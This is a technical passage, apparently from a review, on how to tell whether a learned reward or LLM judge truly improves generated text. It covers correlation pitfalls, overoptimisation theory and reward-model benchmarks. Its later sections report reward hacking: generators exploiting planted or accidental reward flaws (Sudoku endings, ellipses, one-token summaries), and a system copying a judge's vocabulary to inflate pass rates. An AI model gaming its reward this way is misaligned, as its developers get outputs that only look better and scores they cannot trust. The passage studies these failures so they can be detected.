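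A small set of human ratings can correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge prefers a new checkpoint to the old one in 62 per cent of 5,000 pairs. People rate 400 of these pairs and prefer the new checkpoint in 55 per cent. The judge prefers it in 62 per cent of the same 400. Subtracting this seven-point difference from the judge's win rate on all 5,000 pairs gives a corrected win rate of 55 per cent.

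The judge's contribution depends on how often it agrees with people on individual pairs. The standard error is 2.5 points with the 400 human ratings alone. Adding the judge's verdicts with this correction reduces it to 2.3 points if judge and people agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and to 1.7 points if they agree on 90 per cent. Without the correction, the judge's standard error would be only 0.7 points, but its estimate would be seven points too high. The evaluator needs fresh human ratings for each checkpoint, because the judge's bias can grow as the generator learns to write text that models like the judge rate highly.

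## What a correlation between reward and quality shows

An evaluator can correlate learned reward with quality in two ways, and the results can have opposite signs. One is to sample many outputs from one checkpoint and correlate their rewards with their quality scores. The other is to average both scores at every checkpoint of a run and correlate the averages.

A constructed example shows how far apart the two can be. A generator has three possible outputs:

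| Output | Starting probability | Quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B but badly overrates C, which is rare and worthless. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.80 across the starting generator's outputs, but −0.94 across four checkpoints of a run that optimises this reward.

### The slope of the reward-versus-quality curve

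Both figures follow from one identity. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting generator, $R$ the learned reward and $Q$ the quality. Reweight the starting generator by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_s(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{sR(y)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{sR(y)}.$$

This is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/s$, so a larger $s$ means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the logarithm gives

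$$\frac{d}{ds}\log\pi_s(y)=R(y)-\mathbb{E}_s[R],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average under $\pi_s$. Mean quality therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb{E}_s[Q]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q\,(R-\mathbb{E}_s[R])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_s(R,Q).$$

The covariance is the one under the current generator, not the starting one. Putting $R$ in place of $Q$ shows that mean reward rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_s(R)$. Dividing the two rates gives the slope of the reward-versus-quality curve:

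$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_s[Q]}{d\,\mathbb{E}_s[R]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_s(R,Q)}{\mathrm{Var}_s(R)}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary regression of quality on reward across the outputs of one checkpoint. A correlation across outputs therefore predicts the direction of the next small step of training, and nothing beyond that. In the example:

| $s$ | Probability of C | Mean reward | Mean quality | Slope | Correlation across outputs |
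|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.456 | 0.743 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.564 | 0.821 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.798 | 0.476 | −2.18 | −0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.016 | −2.49 | −1.00 |

At first, most of the gain in reward comes from replacing B with A, which improves quality. Meanwhile, C, which has the highest reward, gains probability faster than A or B. The covariance reaches zero near $s=3.8$, where quality peaks, and from then on the extra reward comes mainly from C.

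An evaluator might hope to see this coming by examining the starting generator's outputs more closely. In principle that works. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the whole gain in quality, not just the next step, is a covariance under the starting generator:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[Q]-\mathbb{E}_0[Q]=\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(Q,\ \frac{e^{sR}}{Z(s)}\right).$$

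So samples from the starting generator, each with a reward and a quality score, are enough to estimate the result of ideal training at any $s$. (The estimator printed in the paper mixes up the two rewards in one term, so the theorem is a safer basis for an implementation.) In the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, and more slowly when the optimisation was strong. But those experiments estimated the gain in the same reward that drives the reweighting. Predicting quality from a flawed reward is harder, because the sample may miss outputs that training makes common. In the three-output example, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37 per cent chance of not containing C. Such a sample has a correlation of 1.00 and, if A and B appear equally often, gives a predicted quality of 0.98 at $s=10$, while the true value is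 0.48.

Real training also doesn't follow the ideal path. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward at a given KL divergence than the theoretical limit, while best-of-n came close to it. Plain policy gradient can even favour different outputs from ideal reweighting, because its updates also grow with an output's current probability. In the example, its first step makes A's probability grow proportionally about nine times as fast as C's, whereas ideal reweighting makes C's grow nearly four times as fast as A's. A policy-gradient run could therefore keep improving for much longer before C takes over. If the measured slope between two checkpoints differs clearly from the regression slope across outputs, the optimiser is probably doing something other than reweighting by reward.

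#### Pooling answers to different prompts

The identity holds separately for each prompt, because training can change only the answers. A correlation that pools answers to different prompts can therefore be misleading. Suppose an easy prompt has two equally likely answers with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 and qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two with rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 and qualities of 0.2 and 0.1. Pooling all four answers gives a correlation of 0.96, because answers to the easy prompt score higher on both measures. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, so every step towards higher reward makes the answers worse. Evaluators should compute the covariance within each prompt and average the results.

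### Errors that shrink the gain and errors that reverse it

Whether the slope stays positive depends on how the reward's errors relate to quality. In the most harmless case, the reward is quality plus independent noise, $R=X+Z$. For normally distributed quality and noise, Gao and colleagues give the average quality of outputs with reward $x$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid R=x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

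If the reward is the sum of quality and independent noise with equal variance, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.71. Outputs with a reward 3 points above average are then, on average, 1.5 points better than average, and those 6 points above are 3 points better. The reward overstates the gain by a factor of two, but average quality keeps rising with reward. This overstatement is called regressional error, after regression to the mean.

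The gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments did fall, so something else must have contributed. They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Collecting fresh preference data during training should reduce this problem. If each round of new data resets the fitted gold curve and the distances travelled in the rounds add up to $d$, $k$ rounds raise the final gold reward by $b\,d\log k$. With the earlier example values of $b=0.4$ and $d=4.48$, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to about 4.3. Regressional error would remain. Gao and colleagues derived the predicted gain from their formula and did not test it.

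#### When independent errors cancel out

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, $R=\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)S$. Exponential reweighting then multiplies the probability of outputs with quality $q$ by $e^{s\alpha q}$ and by a second factor,

$$m_s(q)=\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{s(1-\alpha)S}\mid Q=q\big].$$

If the spurious part is independent of quality, $m_s(q)$ is the same for all outputs and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Quality then rises as it would without the spurious part. Quality can fall only if $m_s(q)$ is larger for bad outputs than for good ones, as in the three-output example, where the worst output has by far the largest error.

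This argument works only if the average of $e^{sS}$ is finite, and it is infinite for heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then mean quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. For heavy-tailed errors, they model strong optimisation by keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, mean quality returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

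To see why, suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward equals quality for 999 outputs in 1,000. The remaining output gets an extra error between 10 and 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and unrelated to its quality. Raising the threshold gives:

| Keep outputs with reward above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.89 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

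At a threshold of 2, nearly all the surviving outputs are good. At a threshold of 4, outputs that are really that good are rarer than the errors. An evaluator who had checked 200 outputs beforehand would have had an 82 per cent chance of seeing no errors and measuring a correlation of 1.00.

Mean quality does not drop below zero, its starting value, at any threshold. Errors that are independent of quality can't push it lower, whatever their distribution, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. If a run ends with worse text than it started with, either the reward's errors depend on quality or the training damaged the generator in some other way. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality caused the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models Kwa's group examined looked light-tailed. They add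 that OpenAI's models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they could test.

Zero correlation between error and quality is not enough to rule out such dependence. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the reward adds noise with a variance of 4, but only for outputs whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and reward and quality have a correlation of 0.52. But the easiest way to get a very high reward is to be a mediocre output with a lucky error, so mean quality stays bounded however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because outputs with quality near 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

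#### Correlation among the highest-scoring outputs

Recent mathematical work studies how the correlation changes when only the highest-scoring candidates remain. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), the result depends on whether quality or the gap between reward and quality has the heavier tail. If quality does, optimisation stays useful. As the gap's tail gets heavier, the correlation first tends to zero and then becomes negative, at which point further optimisation does harm. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but they base this on how hard it is to specify human goals, not on measured tails. The proofs also cover only specific families of distributions.

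The correlation is also lower among the outputs with the highest rewards, even when the relationship between reward and quality is the same at every reward level. If reward and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.80, their correlation within the top tenth by reward is only 0.48, because rewards vary much less there. The slope from regressing quality on reward is unchanged. Since a trained generator often produces a narrower range of rewards, the slope is better than the correlation for comparing checkpoints.

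### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" for cases where optimising a flawed reward leads to poor results. Formal definitions differ, and a correlation matters in only one of those below.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. A learned reward and the true reward are hackable if some generator has a higher learned reward than another but a lower true reward. The definition doesn't depend on how likely training is to move from one generator to the other.

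In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point on the true reward. If the learned reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the learned reward is hackable. A learned reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then scores 0.5 on both rewards. This beats always cleaning the kitchen on the learned reward, where the kitchen scores 0, but loses to it on the true reward, where the kitchen scores 1.

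Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When all random policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Text generators sample their tokens, so practically every learned reward is hackable. This rules out a guarantee of safety, but Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also warn that simple behaviours with high true reward and low learned reward could appear early in training and lead developers to trust a reward that later does harm. Output A in the three-output example is similar, with perfect quality but only a middling reward.

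*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a learned reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the starting generator's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a generator optimised for that proxy has a lower true reward than the starting generator. In the three-output example, quality peaks near $s=3.8$ but stays above its starting value until about $s=6.8$. Between these points the generator is overoptimised, but it isn't hacking the reward by this definition.

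Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a starting correlation can guarantee. With $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_R$ as the standard deviations of quality and reward under the starting generator,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]-\mathbb{E}_0[Q]}{\sigma_Q}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_0[R]}{\sigma_R}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)-1$ over the new generator's outputs. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. At $s=4$ in the example, $\chi^2$ is 0.63 and the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.067. The actual gain is 0.079. At $s=10$, $\chi^2$ is 25.7 and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.287. The actual loss is 0.266. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound, which matches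 the actual change exactly in both cases because the error has so little room to vary with only three outputs.

For a language model trained in the usual way, however, the guarantee has little value. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{K}-1$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats. At 20 nats and a starting correlation of 0.80, the learned reward would therefore have to rise by more than 13,000 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in quality. A starting correlation alone can't rule out a fall in quality once the generator has moved that far, though the bound doesn't predict one.

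In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the true reward fell sharply even though the learned reward correlated positively with it. A larger reward model served as the true reward. The starting generator scored 16.37 on this model, and training without a penalty lowered the median over five seeds to 9.16. The median was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, a difference of about one standard error that could easily be chance. For each penalty, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a developer would not normally have. The larger model was also flawed, since they found that a generator could exploit it under strong enough optimisation.

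### Why the two curves of one run correlate so easily

Correlations across checkpoints have problems of their own, which don't depend on the reward at all.

Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. In the SeqGAN run that ChenChengKuan published, the oracle NLLs of the five adversarial-training checkpoints listed earlier have a correlation of −0.81 with the epoch number, even though the epoch number is not computed from the generated text. A simple test is to correlate the learned reward from one run with the quality scores from an unrelated run of the same length. If this correlation is about as high as the correlation within a single run, the latter shows only that both curves have a trend.

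Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same generator, so they don't count as separate observations. Even for two series without a trend, a standard approximation puts the effective number of observations at

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\phi_1\phi_2}{1+\phi_1\phi_2},$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the correlations of each series with itself one checkpoint earlier. If both are 0.9, then 50 checkpoints are worth about five. With 50 independent observations, a correlation of 0.28 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With five, it has to reach 0.88. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help, because it also brings $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ closer to 1.

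The result also depends heavily on where the run ends. With a checkpoint at every whole value of $s$ in the three-output example, the correlation between mean reward and mean quality is:

| Last checkpoint | $s=4$ | $s=6$ | $s=7$ | $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation from $s=0$ to the last checkpoint | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.81 |

A researcher could honestly report any of these figures for the same reward and generator. Published plots involve such choices too. Gao and colleagues cut the reinforcement-learning curves at a proxy score of 1.6 to keep their plot of gold reward against proxy reward readable.

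#### Better ways to analyse the curves

Correlating the changes between checkpoints removes the shared trend but can mislead. From $s=0$ to $s=4$ in the example, quality rises at every step, but the steps with the largest gains in reward have the smallest gains in quality. The correlation between the changes is therefore −0.99, which could be misread as showing that the reward does harm from the start. Dividing each change in quality by the change in reward is more informative. Over the first five steps this gives 1.21, 0.97, 0.62, 0.16 and −0.36, which shows both the early benefit and the turning point. The ratio becomes unstable when the reward barely changes, so the checkpoints should be far enough apart for the change in reward to exceed the sampling noise.

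Noise also affects a simple test for overoptimisation described by Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The test flags a training step if the learned reward rises and independently measured quality falls. If quality is actually constant and measurement errors are independent across checkpoints, measured quality will fall at about half the steps by chance, so a single flagged step is weak evidence.

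Only additional training runs can show how much the result varies. Each run should contribute one number, such as the change in quality between two checkpoints chosen in advance. For example, if five seeds give changes of 0.10, 0.04, 0.12, −0.02 and 0.06, the mean is 0.06 and its standard error is 0.024. The mean is then 2.4 standard errors above zero, less than the 2.8 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with five runs.

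The researcher should also choose the stopping point, such as a set number of updates or a set KL divergence, before looking at quality. Gao and colleagues similarly settled on their best-of-n formula before running its longest test.

### Did the reward cause the gain?

Even a strong correlation across many seeds at a fixed stopping point doesn't show that the reward improved the text, because further training and lost variety can also raise a quality score. Qwen2.5-Math became more accurate even when it trained on random rewards. A good reward model for mathematics would probably have given those checkpoints rising scores too, although it played no part in the training. Scoring the checkpoints of control runs with the learned reward can test for this. If reward and quality also rise together in those runs, the correlation in the main run is no evidence that the reward improved the text.

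A correlation across outputs can mislead for a related reason. Gao and colleagues describe a case where informative answers are both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A generator that adds words without adding information then gets a higher reward for an answer that is no better. Length correlated with quality in the original answers because the longer ones were more informative, and the correlation breaks when the generator changes length without changing the information.

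The table sets out the four possible outcomes of a run and the control that would be most informative in each case.

| Learned reward | Quality | What this supports | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The optimiser works and the text has improved, but the reward may not be the cause | The same training with rewards shuffled among the answers to each prompt |
| Rises | Flat or falls | The optimiser works, but the quality measure does not register the change it rewards | Training on the oracle's score, and a second measure of quality |
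| Flat | Rises | Something other than a higher reward improved the text, or the reward function itself changed | Rescoring every checkpoint with one saved reward, then the shuffled control |
| Flat | Flat or falls | Training is not finding outputs with a higher reward | Training on the oracle's score with the same settings |

When both curves rise, the reward's contribution is the difference in final quality between the real run and the shuffled one, averaged over seeds. That difference can be small even if the correlation between reward and quality within the real run is 0.99.

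Wahi describes a system whose reward rose while its quality stayed flat, though this system revises its prompt instead of its weights. It had to find defects and explain them, and a language model judged the explanations. One revision of the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The second quality measure in the table guards against the opposite mistake, which is to blame the reward when the text has improved in a way the first measure can't detect.

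If the reward is flat while quality rises, the explanation depends on whether the reward function was fixed. When the reward comes from a discriminator that keeps training, it can stay flat even though the generator is improving, as in the grid of saved rewards described earlier. With a fixed reward, the gain must have come from something that doesn't raise the average reward, such as a loss of variety or the effects seen with random rewards.

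If the learned reward and the oracle's quality score both stay flat during training, the reason is often that the samples for each prompt all get nearly the same reward. The variance of the reward is then close to zero, so training can raise the reward only very slowly. If a run trained on the oracle's score instead is also flat, the optimiser or its settings are the more likely cause.

A run can also move from one row of the table to another. A learned reward that equals quality plus a constant gives every output the wrong value, but it ranks all outputs correctly and never causes a decline in quality. Wahi cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that when outputs are selected at the time of use, an imperfect reward can make quality rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An early rise or fall in quality therefore does not prove that the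 reward is safe or useless.

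## Judging a learned reward before training on it

Scoring a fixed test set with a reward model takes far less compute than training a generator against that model, so developers often choose between reward models by their test scores. This works only if the reward model with the better test score also produces the better generator. Several studies have checked whether it does.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

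The usual test score is pairwise accuracy. Each item in the test set has a prompt, two outputs and a label for the better one. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher reward:

$$\text{acc}(R)=\Pr_{(y,y')}\big[\operatorname{sign}(R(y)-R(y'))=\operatorname{sign}(Q(y)-Q(y'))\big],$$

where $R$ is the learned reward and $Q$ the true quality. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

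Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward scores higher, so a reward that gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49 is as accurate as one that gives them 1 and 0.

Accuracy also depends on which outputs are in the pairs. In the earlier three-output example, the reward ranks A and B correctly but overrates C, which the starting generator writes 1 per cent of the time. If we draw pairs of different outputs from that generator, the reward ranks 96 per cent of them correctly. After optimisation at $s=10$, C makes up half of the outputs, and accuracy on pairs drawn the same way falls to 4 per cent, although the reward function hasn't changed. Most public test sets are even less representative of the generator being trained, because their answers come from other models.

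### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the size of the gaps. They define reward variance as the variance of the learned reward over the outputs that a generator $\pi$ writes for one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two sampled outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(R(y)-R(y'))^2\big].$$

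Suppose a generator writes a good answer and a bad one with probability 0.5 each. One reward gives them 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers with perfect accuracy, but their variances are 0.25 and 0.0001. One policy-gradient step of size 1, averaged over samples, raises the probability of the good answer to 0.622 with the first reward and to 0.5025 with the second. With very small steps, reaching a probability of 0.9 takes 50 times as long with the second reward.

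Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a generator with a softmax output, the gradient of the average reward shrinks as the reward's variance does. They also show that the higher derivatives shrink, so the gradient cannot start small and then grow quickly. As a result, the generator's parameters move slowly, and no measure of its outputs, including true quality, can improve quickly. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. In the two-answer example, this bound guarantees a slowdown of at least about 14 times, while the actual slowdown is 50 times.

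A developer could multiply the narrow reward by 50. GRPO does something similar automatically when it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, a step the proof does not cover. But multiplying by a constant helps less if the reward barely separates common outputs while separating rare ones widely, because the multiplication also magnifies the scores of the rare outputs.

A second theorem, for a simplified generator with a separate parameter for each output, shows that policy gradient training can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly even when the learned reward is perfectly accurate. Training can also be fast with a reward that misranks almost every pair of outputs, if it scores one good output far above all the others. Best-of-n sampling uses only the reward's ranking of outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it.

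#### The experiments

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a generator with 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the generator's own outputs rather than from other models' outputs. A sixth reward used the gold reward model's scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing their order. The researchers then trained the generator on each reward by policy gradient in three runs. The paper does not give the order in the last column below, but it is the only order without ties that fits the rank correlations the paper reports.

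| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs | Place by gain in gold reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% own outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% own outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% own outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| No own outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
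| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The squeezed reward made no ranking errors, but the generator trained on it came fifth of six. Among the five trained rewards, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' outputs produced the worst generator. Across all six rewards, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

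For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training directly on the gold reward, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards than under direct training, and it could fall.

These correlations come from six rewards, one of which, the squeezed reward, was built to break the link between accuracy and variance. The five trained rewards rank the same by variance as by accuracy on the generator's own outputs. Without the squeezed reward, the rank correlation between that accuracy and the gain in gold reward rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The experiment therefore shows that training on an accurate reward can be slow, but gives less evidence of how often this happens with the rewards developers train. Its evidence against test sets made from other models' outputs is stronger, because the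 rank correlation between accuracy on those sets and the gain in gold reward is still negative, at −0.30, without the squeezed reward.

A reward model with high variance does not always produce the largest rise in gold reward. In one experiment that trained several generators with four public reward models, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance on every generator and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not the largest rise in gold reward. The best reward model depended on the generator, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every generator.

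### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues sort errors by what they do to true quality during policy-gradient training:

| Error in the learned reward | Effect on true quality |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training can settle on the bad output |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
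| An output gets the wrong score, but one below the generator's average | Usually harmless, because training makes the output rarer anyway |
| An output that the generator almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Can be helpful, because training no longer stalls on it |

Counterintuitively, an error in the learned reward can help training by stopping a mediocre output from gaining probability faster than the best one. Suppose the best output has a probability of 0.01 and a quality of 1, a mediocre output has a probability of 0.29 and a quality of 0.8, and all other outputs have a quality of −1. In the simplest version of the theory, each output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. With correct rewards, the mediocre output's logit rises at 0.365, 25 times as fast as the best output's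 at 0.015. If the reward wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, its logit falls slightly and the best output's rises at 0.020.

The proof that errors on rare outputs are harmless requires those outputs to start with a probability below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version, the limit is proportional to $e^{-10T}$, so each extra unit of training time $T$ makes it about 22,000 times smaller. Output C in the three-output example starts out rare but eventually takes over, so a developer planning a long run shouldn't dismiss such errors.

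A test with real text supports the idea that middling rewards can stall training. Shang and colleagues gave a generator prompts with two formatting constraints each. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and another gave 1 only if the answer met both. When the generator started out much better at one constraint than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with the partial reward but both with the all-or-nothing reward. There were exceptions in which it learned both quickly with the partial reward despite the unequal start. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both versions tended to work.

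The categories have been less useful for prediction. Shang and colleagues built a "harm-aware" accuracy that does not count a misranking as an error if all the worse outputs score below the generator's average reward. They trained four generators with 13 reward models each, running each combination three times, and compared this score with the gain in gold reward. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

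### How well benchmark scores predict training results

A reward model's benchmark score can predict its best-of-n results well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tasks, including maths, programming and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. If the 113 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91, but many are variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

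The result was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But among reward models that suited the generator, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same quality after training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models didn't improve the generator at all.

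The failures occurred when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the generator, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Lineage had the larger effect. The mismatched reward models started from Llama Instruct models, while the generator was a Tulu model. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, so sharing a base was apparently not enough to prevent the failures. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which hides any decline later in training.

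The theory of Razin and colleagues explains part of this contrast. Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking of outputs the generator already writes, while PPO also needs useful gaps between the scores and changes the outputs that the reward model scores.

Smaller comparisons are weak evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, the highest of three benchmarks. The printed coefficients are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, and a correlation of 0.37 among six could easily be due to chance.

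#### When the more accurate judge trains the worse generator

In the story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges were more accurate than direct-answer judges on the fixed test set at every size, but generators trained with direct-answer judges were usually rated higher.

Some checkpoints from partway through a reasoning judge's training also produced better generators than later, more accurate checkpoints did. In the 4-billion-parameter case, training raised the judge's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. The generator trained with the improved judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the generator trained with the original judge was at 542. The study used online DPO and a learned gold model, so this result may not carry over to policy gradients or to human readers.

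#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a judge's reason for preferring an answer is what matters. A judge might correctly choose a sympathetic reply to an upset user but cite the reply's bullet points as the reason. A generator trained with this judge could learn to write bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

To test a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro, a strong language model, write or compile reference reasons for each test pair and check whether the judge's reasons agreed with them. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. The judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on the HelpSteer3 test set, at 74.7 and 74.1 per cent. But RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B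 for 40 per cent. In reinforcement learning, the learned reward rose with both judges, but the generator's benchmark results collapsed with RRM-32B and improved with Qwen3-14B.

On HelpSteer3, the trained generators' average result correlated at 0.366 with the judges' accuracy and 0.947 with their fidelity. Two other test sets gave similar figures. All these correlations come from the same seven judges, and the contrast depends heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. Recomputing the HelpSteer3 correlations from the published scores of the other six gives 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, and six judges are too few to distinguish those values.

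In one pair of judges, the judge with lower fidelity produced a slightly better generator. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts lowered its fidelity from 44.5 to 40.1 per cent, but the generator trained with it scored 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the one trained with the original judge. Checking a judge's reasons is still worthwhile, since it revealed a problem with one judge that measuring accuracy missed, but 0.947 probably overstates how well fidelity predicts the outcome of training.

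### Flaws that training amplifies

A test set can miss a flaw in a learned reward when the flaw affects very few of the test examples. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) planted such flaws in the reward for a task with a definite right answer, in which a generator had to complete a Sudoku grid from its beginning. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid.

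| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Test accuracy | Average reward during training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of a million examples are invalid grids labelled valid, and only these end in 7 | 99.3% | rose above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid examples repeat a digit among the last nine numbers | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | rose above 0.8 | under 10% |

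In the experiment with mislabelled grids, about 85 per cent of the generator's grids ended in 7 after reinforcement learning. A generator trained only by maximum likelihood on the same noisy examples completed 74.7 per cent of grids correctly, so reinforcement learning had turned a tiny labelling error into the main behaviour.

The figures for the repeated-digit flaw cover only the first 1,500 training steps. Checking the generator's grids early in training would therefore have exposed the problem, even though the classifier was nearly perfect on its own test set. In the experiment where every example ended in 1, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings.

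Similar flaws occurred without anyone planting them. In a set of translations marked by experts, 98.3 per cent of ellipses had no error marked, so a reward trained on these marks scored ellipses highly. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the generator's translations contained an ellipsis, and BLEU had fallen from 23.1 to 21.0 or less. In another experiment, the reward scored summaries for faithfulness to their sources. None of its training summaries was shorter than seven tokens, and the generator learned to write summaries of one or two tokens.

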